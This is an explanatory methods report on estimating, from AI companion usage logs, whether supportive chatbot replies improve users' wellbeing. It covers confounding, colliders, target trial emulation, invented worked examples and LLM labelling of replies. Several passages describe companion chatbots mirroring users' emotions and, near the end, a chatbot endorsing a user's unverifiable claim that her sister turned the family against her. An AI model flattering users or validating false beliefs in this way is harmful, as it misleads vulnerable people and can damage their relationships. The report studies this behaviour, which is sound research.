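# Estimating from usage logs whether supportive replies by AI companions improve users' wellbeing

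## The question, the logs and the basic causal ideas

AI companions are chatbots that people use for company, comfort or romance. Replika and Character.AI are built for that purpose, but general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also become companions once people start to confide in them. *AI Companions* (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a Stanford workshop, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". A survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, reported in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports this view. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

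Many of the messages that AI companions send are supportive replies, meaning that they mainly encourage, comfort or validate the user. Analysts need a written coding scheme to settle borderline cases. Suppose a user writes that she froze in front of her whole team and wants to quit. A supportive reply might be "That sounds mortifying, and I'm sorry. Freezing once doesn't cancel two years of good work." The chatbot could instead have told her to email her manager, or asked what happened just before she froze. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a qualitative study of Reddit discussions, traces the support that users describe to validation, reflective prompting and companionship. It also finds that forum members disagree about whether the comfort leads to dependency.

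The question is whether a comforting message from an AI companion leaves a user better off a week later than she would have been without it. The cleanest way to answer it would be an experiment that randomly chooses which users receive support and compares them with those who don't. But experiments on distressed people are slow and ethically awkward, and operators already have records of many conversations in which some users received support and others did not. The difficulty is estimating from those records what the experiment would have found.

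### What a usage log holds, and who wants the answer

A usage log is the stored record of messages, times, accounts and settings from a deployed chatbot. The analyst picks one reply in each conversation, called the index reply, and sorts everything else by whether it came before or after that reply. The context is everything the model received before writing the index reply: the conversation so far, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), stored memories and settings. Engagement is how much the user goes on using the chatbot after the index reply, measured in messages, session length, active days and return visits. Logs usually don't record wellbeing, so the operator has to ask users about it or someone has to infer it from what users write.

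Outside researchers normally work with much less than this. Zhang and colleagues had a lot of text, but from rather few people. The 237 survey participants who donated their chat histories contributed 464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI that contained the conversations but not the settings behind them, so two characters with quite different instructions could look alike in the transcripts.

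An operator's own log can cover millions of accounts. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its user data up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It also reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. Who may analyse such records is a separate question from whether they are statistically useful.

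Operators want to know whether supportive replies improve wellbeing because they choose how their chatbots respond, and a mistaken estimate could lead them to train out a behavior that helps people. Lawmakers want to know too. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and argues for safeguards aimed at documented harms. That approach requires being able to tell harms the chatbot caused from those the user already had. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Linthicum and colleagues regard the net effect of companions as an open empirical question and point out that platform developers have the real-world data needed to study it.

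### Replies follow the user's mood

Companion users differ from other people before they send their first message. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and that companionship users reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users in two waves, links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. The chatbots may have made these users unhappier, or unhappy people may have sought out chatbots. The same ambiguity applies to individual replies within the app, because what a chatbot writes depends on the user's state.

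*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) measured how the emotion in a chatbot's reply depends on the emotion in the user's message. The researchers collected screenshots that people had posted to Reddit forums about AI companions between January 2022 and December 2023, and used a vision-language model to convert more than 30,000 of them into text, which yielded 216,345 turns. A classifier tuned on Reddit comments scored each turn from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. For each emotion, the researchers regressed the score of the chatbot's reply on the score of the user turn just before it, with a separate baseline for each conversation.

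All eight slopes were positive. They were steepest for joy (0.333) and love (0.308), lower for sadness (0.166) and anger (0.113), and lowest for surprise (0.068). A slope of 0.166 means that when one user message scores 0.6 higher on sadness than another, the reply to it scores about 0.1 higher on average. This is a modest association for any single emotion. Chu, Gerard and colleagues also report a mean cosine similarity of 0.46 between the user's and the chatbot's emotional profiles across all eight emotions, where 1 would mean identical proportions. That figure deserves less weight than the slopes because the scores cannot go below zero, so even unrelated messages would show some similarity. For seven of the eight emotions, the user's turn was more often the first to cross a score of 0.5.

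People post screenshots that are funny, shocking or touching, so the sample leans towards the extreme. The excerpts are short (a median of five turns) and the chatbots are those of 2022 and 2023. Mirroring also differs from support, because a sad reply to a sad message may comfort the user or merely commiserate. So we can't use the slopes to estimate how often a distressed user receives a supportive reply, but they do give good reason to think that the user's prior state shapes the reply, which is enough to bias a naive comparison.

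Chu, Wu and colleagues coded about 47,000 turns from Character.AI, Replika and the newer GPT-4.1. Roughly 24% of the user turns showed distress and 67% showed no vulnerability. They used the data to estimate each platform's response policy, the rule, usually partly random, that determines a chatbot's reply in a given context. GPT-4.1's probability of sending a caring message was 16 percentage points higher in conversations about emotional support than in casual ones, even when the user's latest message was neutral, so its replies evidently depend on the earlier conversation too. But when users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika tended to ask follow-up questions. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that comfort goes mainly to distressed users. It probably often does, but on a platform that responds to distress with advice, the bias would be smaller or could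 be in the opposite direction.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, attribute the problem to the user and chatbot writing the conversation together. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll each talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon steers the exchange back to courtesy, while the troll opens with an insult and the hostility escalates. The chatbot has the same instructions in both conversations, but the two users end up reading very different messages because of who they already were. Even randomly assigning the instructions would therefore not make the individual replies random.

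### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of support by comparing two possible versions of the same week. $Y(1)$ is the user's wellbeing a week after a supportive index reply, and $Y(0)$ is the same user's wellbeing a week after the alternative reply, given at the same moment. These are the user's potential outcomes, and the effect of support on that user is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. We can observe only one of the two outcomes. The user who froze in front of her team received one reply, so we can't observe what her wellbeing would have been after the other.

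If a chatbot gave a user support on Monday and advice on Thursday, the outcome on Thursday doesn't reliably show how the user would have felt on Monday with advice, because the user may have been in quite a different state on each day. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, gives a similar warning about a headache that persisted without aspirin last time and went away with it this time. These are two separate headaches, and the second might have passed without aspirin.

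Single effects are out of reach, but averages may not be. Let $S = 1$ mark conversations in which the index reply was supportive and $S = 0$ the others. The average effect on the treated, or ATT, is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes among conversations that did receive support:

$$\text{ATT} = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = 1\,].$$

The log gives $E[Y(1) \mid S=1]$ directly, as the average observed wellbeing after supportive replies. It does not give $E[Y(0) \mid S=1]$, which is how those same users would have fared without support. A raw comparison quietly substitutes the users who received no support. Adding and subtracting the missing quantity shows the price of doing so:

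$$E[Y \mid S=1] - E[Y \mid S=0] = \text{ATT} + \big(E[Y(0) \mid S=1] - E[Y(0) \mid S=0]\big).$$

The term in large brackets is the selection bias, which is how much the supported and unsupported users would have differed if nobody had received support. Random assignment makes it zero on average, but in a usage log it can be any size.

### One diagram

A diagram that includes the causes of selection bias helps an analyst decide which variables to hold fixed and which to leave alone. It has "supportive reply" on the left, "wellbeing a week later" on the right, and an arrow from the reply to wellbeing. That arrow represents part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate.

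"Distress before the reply" is above them, with one arrow down to the reply and another to later wellbeing. Distress is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the kind of reply given and the user's later wellbeing. It creates an association between the two even if support has no effect. The remedy is to compare users who were equally distressed.

A comforting reply might give a user the courage to phone a friend that evening, and the call might then improve the user's wellbeing. In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from the reply to the call and another from the call to wellbeing. The call is a mediator, a variable through which the reply affects wellbeing. An analyst who compares only users who made the call, or only users who didn't, misses the part of the benefit that came through the call.

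The variable "returns to the app next day" goes at the bottom of the sheet. The reply has an arrow to it, since users who felt comforted may come back for more. "A bad day at work tomorrow" also has an arrow to it, because bad days send people back to their companion, and another arrow to wellbeing. The return visit is therefore a collider, a variable caused by two others. It causes no bias if left out of the analysis, but it does if the analyst keeps only the users who came back. Users who received support may have come back because they liked it, while those who didn't receive it needed another reason, often a bad day. Among returning users, the unsupported ones have therefore had worse days, and support looks beneficial even if it had no effect on wellbeing.

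The call and the return visit are both post-treatment variables: they occur after the index reply and may be affected by it. A workable rule is to adjust for the common causes that came before the reply and not for anything that came after it. This rule is easy to break with logs because they contain a lot of engagement data, and later engagement can be both a mediator and a collider.

### Ten thousand conversations

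In this invented example, a log holds 10,000 conversations, each with a different user. Before the index reply, 4,000 of the users are distressed and 6,000 are calm. The chatbot gives a supportive reply to 75% of the distressed users and 25% of the calm ones. A week later, a survey classifies each user as "well" or "not well".

Without support, 40% of distressed users and 70% of calm users would be well. Support raises each figure by 5 percentage points, to 45% and 75%.

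| Users | Index reply | Conversations | Well a week later | Share well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | Supportive | 3,000 | 1,350 | 45% |
| Distressed | Other | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Calm | Supportive | 1,500 | 1,125 | 75% |
| Calm | Other | 4,500 | 3,150 | 70% |
| All | Supportive | 4,500 | 2,475 | 55.0% |
| All | Other | 5,500 | 3,550 | 64.5% |

An analyst who looks only at the last two rows finds that 55.0% of supported users are well, compared with 64.5% of the rest. Support appears to lower the share of users who are well by 9.5 percentage points.

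Because the example is invented, the missing potential outcome is known. If the 4,500 supported users had received the other kind of reply, 40% of the 3,000 distressed users and 70% of the 1,500 calm users would have been well. That is 1,200 plus 1,050, or 2,250 people, which is 50.0% of the group. The ATT is therefore 55.0 − 50.0 = +5.0 points, and the selection bias is 50.0 − 64.5 = −14.5 points. Together they make up the raw difference of −9.5 points. The bias is this large because two thirds of the supported users were already distressed, compared with fewer than one in five of the unsupported users. If an operator trusted the raw difference and switched support off, 225 fewer of those 4,500 users would be well.

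Comparing users within each group corrects the estimate. The difference is 45% − 40% = 5 points among distressed users and 75% − 70% = 5 points among calm users. To get the ATT, the analyst averages the two differences, weighting each group by its share of the supported conversations (two thirds distressed, one third calm). The weights don't affect the result here because both differences are 5, but they would if support helped one group more than the other. If the chatbot had instead chosen every reply by tossing a fair coin, each kind of reply would have gone to 2,000 distressed and 3,000 calm users. Then 63% of users would have been well after support and 58% without it, so the raw difference would have been correct without adjustment.

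Reversals like this turn up in real data. Ding reworks a classic comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and a small puncture in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet open surgery did better both among patients with smaller stones (93% to 87%) and among those with larger stones (73% to 69%). Doctors had used open surgery on 77% of the patients with larger stones and only 24% of those with smaller ones, so the better treatment got more of the harder cases. Statisticians call this the Yule–Simpson paradox. It can occur with associations but not with causal effects, because the overall causal effect is a weighted average of the effects in the subgroups, and an average of two positive numbers cannot be negative.

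Two conditions made the repair possible. One is overlap, which means that comparable contexts sometimes get a supportive reply and sometimes do not. If the chatbot had comforted every distressed user, the log would hold 4,000 supported distressed users and nobody to compare them with, and a larger log would not help. The ATT requires only that every kind of conversation that received support has unsupported counterparts. Calm users whom the chatbot never comforted would fall outside the group the ATT covers.

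The other condition is no unmeasured confounding, the assumption that, given the recorded variables, the kind of reply is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It holds by construction in the example, because distress is the only confounder and the log records it without error. Real distress varies in degree and is associated with loneliness, sleeplessness and trouble at home, some of which the user never mentions. Adjustment then means matching on many variables, and the estimate can depend on which ones are available. In Ding's analysis of a job training programme, trainees earned about 8,500 dollars less than other workers before adjustment and about 1,070 dollars more after adjustment for all the recorded background variables. Adjusting for one more variable, had it been recorded, might have changed the estimate again.

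The first steps are to define the effect, label the replies and measure wellbeing. The next are to match comparable conversations, look for what the logs leave out and test how much a hidden confounder could change the answer. The report then covers engagement after the reply and support repeated over weeks. It ends by comparing log-based estimates with randomised experiments and explaining what conclusions such estimates can support.

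## Specifying the effect to estimate

In the invented log of 10,000 conversations, support raised the share of users who were well by 5 percentage points compared with "other" replies. An operator couldn't do much with that estimate, because "other" might mean advice, small talk or a crisis line's phone number. The operator could also respond in different ways, such as rewording one reply, changing the chatbot's general tone or replacing the model. These decisions depend on different effects, and a good estimate of one effect can be a bad estimate of another.

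### Four effects behind one question

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers often conflate when they treat a conversation as a cause. Their definitions are meant for political science experiments, but four fit companion logs with little change. In the table, $H$ is the context, $a$ is a supportive reply, $d$ is a feature of the reply, $e$ is a total amount of support and $\pi$ is a response policy. A prime marks the alternative, as in $a'$.

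| Effect | Definition | What changes | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | $E[Y(H,a) - Y(H,a')]$ | One reply, with the context held fixed | Which of two replies to send at this kind of moment |
| Feature | $E[Y(d) - Y(d')]$ | One attribute of the reply, such as comfort | Which attributes to reward in training |
| Dose | $E[Y(e) - Y(e')]$ | The support a user receives in total | Whether to limit support |
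| Policy | $E[Y(\pi) - Y(\pi')]$ | The rule that produces every reply | Whether to deploy a more supportive model |

The message effect compares different replies to the same user at the same point in the same conversation, which is closest to what most people have in mind. Estimating it from a log requires both overlap and no unmeasured confounding within each exact context. Fresh and Shin add a consistency requirement, that a reply must amount to the same intervention wherever it occurs. In their example, a chatbot tells two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. This sounds sincere after a long and respectful exchange but patronising after a series of dismissive answers. The effect of "I'm here for you" from a companion could also depend on what came before it.

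Hardly any two long conversations are the same, so researchers usually group contexts by a summary, such as the user's distress, the topic and the tone so far, and estimate the effect within each group. But the summary has to capture everything that influenced both the reply and the user's later wellbeing.

Fresh and Shin's first proposition describes the bias that results when the recorded history falls short of this. A user's temperament affects what she types, and through that the reply she gets, but it also affects how she feels a week later. Among users with the same recorded context $h$, the observed difference between the two replies misses the message effect by

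$$\big(E[Y(h,a)\mid A=a,h]-E[Y(h,a)\mid h]\big)-\big(E[Y(h,a')\mid A=a',h]-E[Y(h,a')\mid h]\big),$$

where $A$ is the reply the user actually received. The left-hand bracket is the gap between the users who received support and everyone in that recorded context, supposing that all of them had received it. The right-hand bracket is the same gap for the alternative. Suppose a companion comforts mainly those distressed users who told it about a bereavement last month, and the analyst's extract covers only this week. The supported users would have fared worse than the rest whatever the chatbot wrote, so support would look less helpful than it is. Whether an operator who keeps the full context can avoid this is a matter for a later section.

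The policy effect is easier to estimate if the operator can run an experiment. If users are randomly assigned to two versions of the chatbot, the difference in average wellbeing between the groups estimates the effect, and nobody has to label messages. Each version has to stay the same throughout the study and not depend on what other users say, so a mid-study update or a model that learns from everyone's chats would spoil the comparison. Logs without random assignment are harder to use. If everyone moved to the new model on the same day, for example, a before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of whatever else changed that month. Even with an experiment, the policy effect doesn't show whether the comfort itself helped, because it averages over very different conversations. An instruction to be supportive might lead one user into an hour of conversation and another into a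 two-line exchange.

The dose effect is the effect of accumulated support, measured for instance as the number of supportive replies in a month or their share of all replies. More support is not necessarily better. Fresh and Shin suggest that trust might rise with empathy up to a point and then fall once the empathy starts to seem forced. Because a dose adds up a feature over many replies, anything that confounds the feature also confounds the dose. A later section describes the methods needed to estimate the dose effect.

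### Comfort rarely comes alone

A supportive reply may also be longer than other replies, or contain more questions or less advice. Fresh and Shin's second proposition is that comparing replies with and without a feature mixes the effect of that feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. They call this feature bundling. Randomly assigning replies doesn't solve the problem, because the supportive replies may still differ from the others in these ways.

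Suppose a chatbot randomly gives 1,000 users a supportive reply and another 1,000 a different kind of reply. Of the supportive replies, 70% also ask a question, compared with 20% of the others. If the replies offered no comfort and asked no question, 50% of users would be well a week later. Comfort raises that share by 2 percentage points, and a question raises it by 6.

| Index reply | Asks a question | Conversations | Well a week later | Share well |
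|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Yes | 700 | 406 | 58% |
| Supportive | No | 300 | 156 | 52% |
| Other | Yes | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| Other | No | 800 | 400 | 50% |

Overall, 56.2% of the supported users are well, compared with 51.2% of the rest. This 5-point difference is the right estimate for an operator choosing between this chatbot's supportive replies and its other replies. But only 2 of the 5 points come from comfort. The other 3 come from questions, because asking one adds 6 points and supportive replies are 50 percentage points more likely to do so. An operator who attributed the whole difference to comfort and added a sympathetic sentence to the other replies would gain 2 points instead of the expected 5.

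The analyst can recover the 2 points here by making separate comparisons among replies that ask a question and among replies that don't. More generally, estimating a feature's effect requires a record of every accompanying feature that matters, or good reason to think that the unrecorded ones are unrelated to comfort. Tact is harder to record than length or question marks, which are easy to count.

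In a short reply, comfort takes up room that advice could have filled, so giving less advice may be part of being supportive in practice. Holding the amount of advice fixed gives the effect of adding comfort to that advice, whereas letting it vary gives the effect of offering comfort partly in place of advice. Both effects are reasonable to estimate, but an analyst who adjusts for every feature in the coding scheme may estimate the first and mistake it for the second.

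### Support instead of what?

The alternative can be just as mixed. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) covers treatments whose versions have different effects, such as an operation performed by surgeons of unequal skill. It also covers categories that researchers impose afterwards. In one example, they measure loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80 and then split people at 35. Among 229 older adults, those above the cut-off later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85), after adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other background variables.

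Nobody can assign a person to a loneliness score "above 35". If there is no unmeasured confounding, the estimate corresponds to an odd trial in which each person gets a loneliness score drawn at random from those of similar people, with one arm drawing from scores above 35 and the other from scores at or below 35.

Supportive replies fit this pattern, because the chatbot writes a particular message and a coder labels it later. With $k$ for the exact message, the comparison in context $h$ is

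$$\sum_k E[Y(k)\mid h]\,P(k\mid S=1,h)\;-\;\sum_k E[Y(k)\mid h]\,P(k\mid S=0,h).$$

The effect of "support" here is the effect of receiving a random draw from the supportive messages this chatbot writes in a given context, rather than a random draw from its other messages. The probability of drawing each message is specific to one chatbot in one period, so an update can change the effect of "support" without changing the effect of any single message.

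In the earlier log, 40% of the 1,000 unsupported distressed users were well a week later, compared with 45% of the supported ones. Suppose the chatbot chose at random among four kinds of reply for the unsupported users.

| Alternative reply | Conversations | Well a week later | Share well | Effect of support instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 400 | 192 | 48% | −3 points |
| Neutral reply | 400 | 144 | 36% | +9 points |
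| Disagreement | 150 | 39 | 26% | +19 points |
| Referral | 50 | 25 | 50% | −5 points |
| All four | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | +5 points |

Support does 5 points better than the mixture but worse than advice or referral. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a treatment can be better than the control condition on average but worse than some versions of it, for instance when people rarely receive the best version. If an update changed the mixture to 700 replies with advice, 100 neutral ones, 50 disagreements and 150 referrals, 46% of the unsupported users would be well, and the effect of support would fall from +5 points to −1.

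Variation among the alternatives to a supportive reply is a bigger problem for the ATT than variation among the supportive replies themselves. Each supported user received one particular message, and the outcome data record how she fared afterwards. But how she would have fared otherwise depends on the alternative, which the analyst has to specify. VanderWeele and Hernan therefore define the effect on the treated for a control condition with only one version.

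The alternative to compare with supportive replies should depend on the decision the estimate will inform. A comparison with advice helps decide whether a companion should console people or help them solve the problem, and a comparison with neutral replies helps decide whether to add warmth at all. Disagreement is the relevant alternative if the worry is that a chatbot validates beliefs it ought to challenge, and referral is relevant if the user may need help from a person.

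Advice is probably the fairest comparison for supportive replies. Hernán and Robins (2016, *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*) warn that confounding can be especially serious when researchers compare an active treatment with no treatment rather than another active one. A chatbot tends to comfort or advise people who have told it about a problem, while many neutral replies go to people who haven't mentioned any. Referrals presumably go mostly to users in crisis, and there may be few similar users among those who receive supportive replies.

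### The trial the analysis should imitate

Hernán and Robins recommend a method that requires the analyst to make these choices explicit. The analyst first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then imitates it as closely as the data allow. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two steps.

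The middle column of the table specifies a trial of one supportive reply. The right-hand column applies the same headings to the design that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* to estimate how engaging with Replika affects people.

| Component | One supportive reply (invented) | Replika users on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults whose latest message describes a personal problem, with two weeks of earlier use on record | People who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025 |
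| Treatment | A supportive index reply | Engaging with Replika |
| Alternative | A reply that mainly gives advice | Using other chatbots, using voice assistants, or not posting about AI assistants, as separate comparisons |
| Assignment | Random within each type of context, imitated by matching | Imitated by matching on propensity scores |
| Start of follow-up | The moment the chatbot sends the index reply | First post or comment in any of seven Replika forums |
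| Outcome and date | Wellbeing survey seven days later | Signs of grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts over the next year |
| Estimand | ATT | Change from the year before to the year after, relative to the comparison group |

In a randomised trial, eligibility, assignment and follow-up all begin at essentially the same moment, called time zero. Analysts of a log have to define that moment themselves. They must decide who is in the study and which group each person belongs to using only what had happened by time zero, and count only outcomes that come later.

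Yuan and colleagues use a vaguer start date. They searched 47,923 posts by 10,643 people and kept the 3,451 people who had used one of the two phrases. They set each person's start date at their first post or comment in a Replika forum, which could be long before they used the qualifying phrase. Someone who commented once in March and wrote about "my Replika" in November is included from March, while someone who commented in March, lost interest and left is excluded. Whether someone counts as a user can therefore depend on an attachment that grew after the start date. If people who become lonelier also become more attached to their companion, the sample will over-represent people who became lonelier. This selection could partly explain the increases the study found in language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, though it is hard to say how much.

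The first post is also a poor stand-in for first use. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post by somebody wondering whether Replika is worth the money and another by somebody who has already spent a year with a companion. If each was that person's first post, the inferred start date would be too early for the first person and a year too late for the second.

Late start dates have misled medical researchers. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a comparison of women already taking hormone therapy with women who weren't suggested that the therapy protected against coronary heart disease. A later randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Women whom the therapy had harmed early on were less likely to be in the observational sample. When other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women just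 starting the therapy with women not starting it, they found an increase in risk similar to the trial's. Samples of long-standing companion app users have a similar problem, since people the app upset may have deleted it.

Hansford and colleagues also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. Such errors can be large. In one analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a careless design gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. Imitating the design of an actual trial gave 1.12, with a confidence interval that included 1, meaning no effect.

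In a chatbot log, the easiest way to make this mistake is to label whole sessions instead of one index reply. Suppose 1,000 distressed users each start a session, a coin toss decides whether the chatbot's first reply is supportive, and support has no effect on anything. Half the users leave after that reply and half stay. A week later, 30% of those who left and 50% of those who stayed are well. Of the 250 who stay after an unsupportive first reply, 200 receive some support later in the session.

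With the first reply as the index reply, 40% of each group are well, which correctly shows no effect. But if sessions are sorted by whether they contained any support, 300 of the 700 users who received support are well (43%), compared with 100 of the 300 who did not (33%). The apparent benefit of nearly 10 points arises because users who stayed longer had more chances to receive support and were better off anyway.

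The timing of a single reply is easier to handle than that of many medical treatments, because a reply arrives at once. Surgery may follow a diagnosis by months, which leaves researchers unsure how to classify patients who are still waiting. But the same user may become eligible for a reply hundreds of times. Hernán and Robins suggest either choosing one eligible moment per person, such as the first or a random one, or treating every eligible moment as the start of its own small trial. The second option includes the same people repeatedly, so it requires adjusting the standard errors.

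A careful protocol doesn't make the choice of reply random. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* credits emulation mainly with correcting timing errors in study design, and Hansford and colleagues stress that confounding remains. But a written protocol lets readers see which trial the analyst had in mind. Researchers publishing such studies can follow the TARGET statement, a reporting guideline published in September 2025, according to CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*.

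### From a good reply to a good policy

A well-specified effect can still be the wrong one for the decision. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020), which deals with platforms such as text-based counselling services, starts with a decision a platform might make about which agents to assign to conversations, then works out which effect that decision depends on. Operators of AI companions would also benefit from choosing the effect to estimate this way.

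The ATT, for example, is informative about withdrawing support from the people who now receive it, but it may be a poor guide to extending support to others. Suppose that in the log of 10,000 conversations, support had raised the share of distressed users who were well by 8 points and lowered the share of calm users who were well by 1 point. The ATT would still be 5 points, because two thirds of the supported users were distressed. But 4,500 of the 5,500 unsupported users were calm, so the average effect of extending support to all 5,500 would be only about 0.6 points.

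Repetition opens a wider gap. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines the long-term effect of changing one decision while the existing policy makes all the others, before and after. Qian developed this for trials of phone prompts that encourage healthy behaviour, where people can tire of the prompts. In one of the examples, each treatment adds $\beta$ to the final outcome, but every pair of consecutive treatments costs $\alpha$. If the policy treats at random with probability $p$, one treatment in the middle of the sequence has the effect

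$$\beta - 2\alpha p,$$

because it has two neighbours, each of which is a treatment with probability $p$. The more often the policy treats, the less each treatment achieves.

Suppose a companion sends ten replies, each supportive with probability 0.3. Let $\beta$ and $\alpha$ both be 2 points on a wellbeing scale, so that a second supportive reply in a row adds nothing. Making one reply supportive, other than the first or last, then improves wellbeing by 2 − 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 points on average. Under this policy, the ten replies contribute an average of 10 × 2 × 0.3 − 9 × 2 × 0.3² ≈ 4.4 points. If the operator concluded from the correct single-reply estimate that support helps, and made every reply supportive, the total would fall to 10 × 2 − 9 × 2 = 2 points, less than half the original benefit.

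A reply can also change later opportunities to help the user. In another of Qian's examples, a treatment makes people less likely to be eligible for the next one, which reduces its long-term effect by the benefit they miss. Similarly, a comforted user might stop mentioning a problem and so never receive the advice that would have solved it. A new policy would also change the contexts in which replies are sent, because users who come to expect comfort may confide more or argue less. The message effect excludes all of these effects because it holds the context fixed.

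The effect can also depend on timing. When Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a trial that randomly sent people suggestions to be active, early suggestions had a larger effect on activity habits at the end of the study than later ones did. Supportive replies may work differently from exercise prompts, but an estimate based mostly on users in their first weeks may not apply to people who have confided in the same companion for a year.

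## Labelling supportive replies and measuring wellbeing

The trial of one supportive reply requires knowing whether the index reply mainly offered support or advice, and how the user was doing a week later. Usage logs normally record neither. Mistakes in labelling the reply or measuring the outcome can make a real effect look smaller, and some can make an effect appear where there is none.

### Coding the replies

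Chu, Wu and colleagues estimated response policies using a coding scheme that sorts each user message into one of five categories: distress with an outside cause, distress without one, requests for help with a personal problem, statements of significant belief, and everything else. It sorts each chatbot reply into one of seven categories.

| Category | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
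| Boundary, pushback or referral | Corrects, challenges or redirects the user, or suggests outside help | 2.1% |
| Relational caring | Tells the user that the chatbot is there for them | 6.3% |
| Functional support | Gives advice, options or exercises | 15.2% |
| Follow-up question | Asks the user to say more or to reflect | 18.2% |
| Emotional validation | Affirms the user's feelings and does nothing else | 10.6% |
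| Belief agreement | Endorses what the user believes | 1.9% |
| Other | Small talk, roleplay, tasks and missed cues | 45.7% |

The categories closest to a supportive reply are relational caring and emotional validation, which together make up about 17% of replies. A reply that acknowledges a hard day and then suggests a breathing exercise counts as functional support, and one that acknowledges the hard day and then asks about it counts as a follow-up question. Comparing support with advice under this scheme therefore means comparing comfort alone with advice that may include comfort. To estimate the effect of including comfort in a reply, an analyst should instead record separately whether each reply contains comfort, advice or a question.

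Two of the researchers coded 1,000 turns in ten rounds to develop the scheme, and the team merged or split categories after each round. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the whole corpus. The prompt for each turn included up to four earlier turns and no later ones. Labels for index replies need the same restriction, because a label that took account of the user's reaction would partly measure an outcome of the reply.

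To check the labels, two of the researchers independently coded 300 exchanges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.70 and 0.59 between Gemini and each of them, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But these figures combine user and chatbot turns, and they don't show that the model handled some categories badly. The next table gives precision and recall for five kinds of reply, with one figure for each human coder. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the coder agreed with, and recall is the share of the coder's labels that the model also assigned.

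| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | 0.85, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.34 |
| Relational caring | 0.74, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.30 |
| Follow-up question | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| Emotional validation | 0.50, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.52 |
| Belief agreement | 0.91, 0.55 | 0.31, 0.46 |

Gemini identified only about a third of the replies that the human coders classed as boundary-setting, pushback or referral. Its main error was labelling these replies, and replies that agreed with the user's beliefs, as validation. One coder judged that half of the replies Gemini labelled as validation were something else. These errors had little effect on the original study, whose main finding concerned follow-up questions, but they would be serious in a study of support, because the supportive group would include replies that challenged the user.

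The pushback category also combines replies that may have quite different effects. Chu and colleagues found that 54% of GPT-4.1's replies in this category were referrals to outside help and 17% were substantive disagreement. For Replika, 11% were referrals and 54% were disagreement. An analyst comparing support with "pushback or referral" would therefore mostly be studying referral on GPT-4.1 and disagreement on Replika.

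The labels also depend on which model assigns them. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled a fifth of the corpus using the same prompts and agreed with Gemini on 86.5% of the user turns but only 75.6% of the replies. Some of this disagreement probably arises because some of the concepts are subjective. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared language models and crowdworkers with experts. The models were much more reliable than the crowdworkers and generally reliable in the same contexts as the experts. But the experts agreed more about clear, observable behaviours than about subjective qualities. A rule such as "tells the user that the chatbot is available" should therefore produce better labels than "sounds warm".

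### Comfort, validation and agreement

Suppose a user writes that her sister has turned the whole family against her. The chatbot could comfort her ("I'm here for as long as you want to talk"), validate her feelings ("Being shut out by your own family hurts") or agree with her belief ("You're right, she's been working against you"). All three replies sound kind, and a coder with a single "supportive" box would probably tick it for all of them. But in the third, the chatbot endorses a claim about the sister's motives that it can't check, and if the claim is false, the reply could lead the user to lose a relationship.

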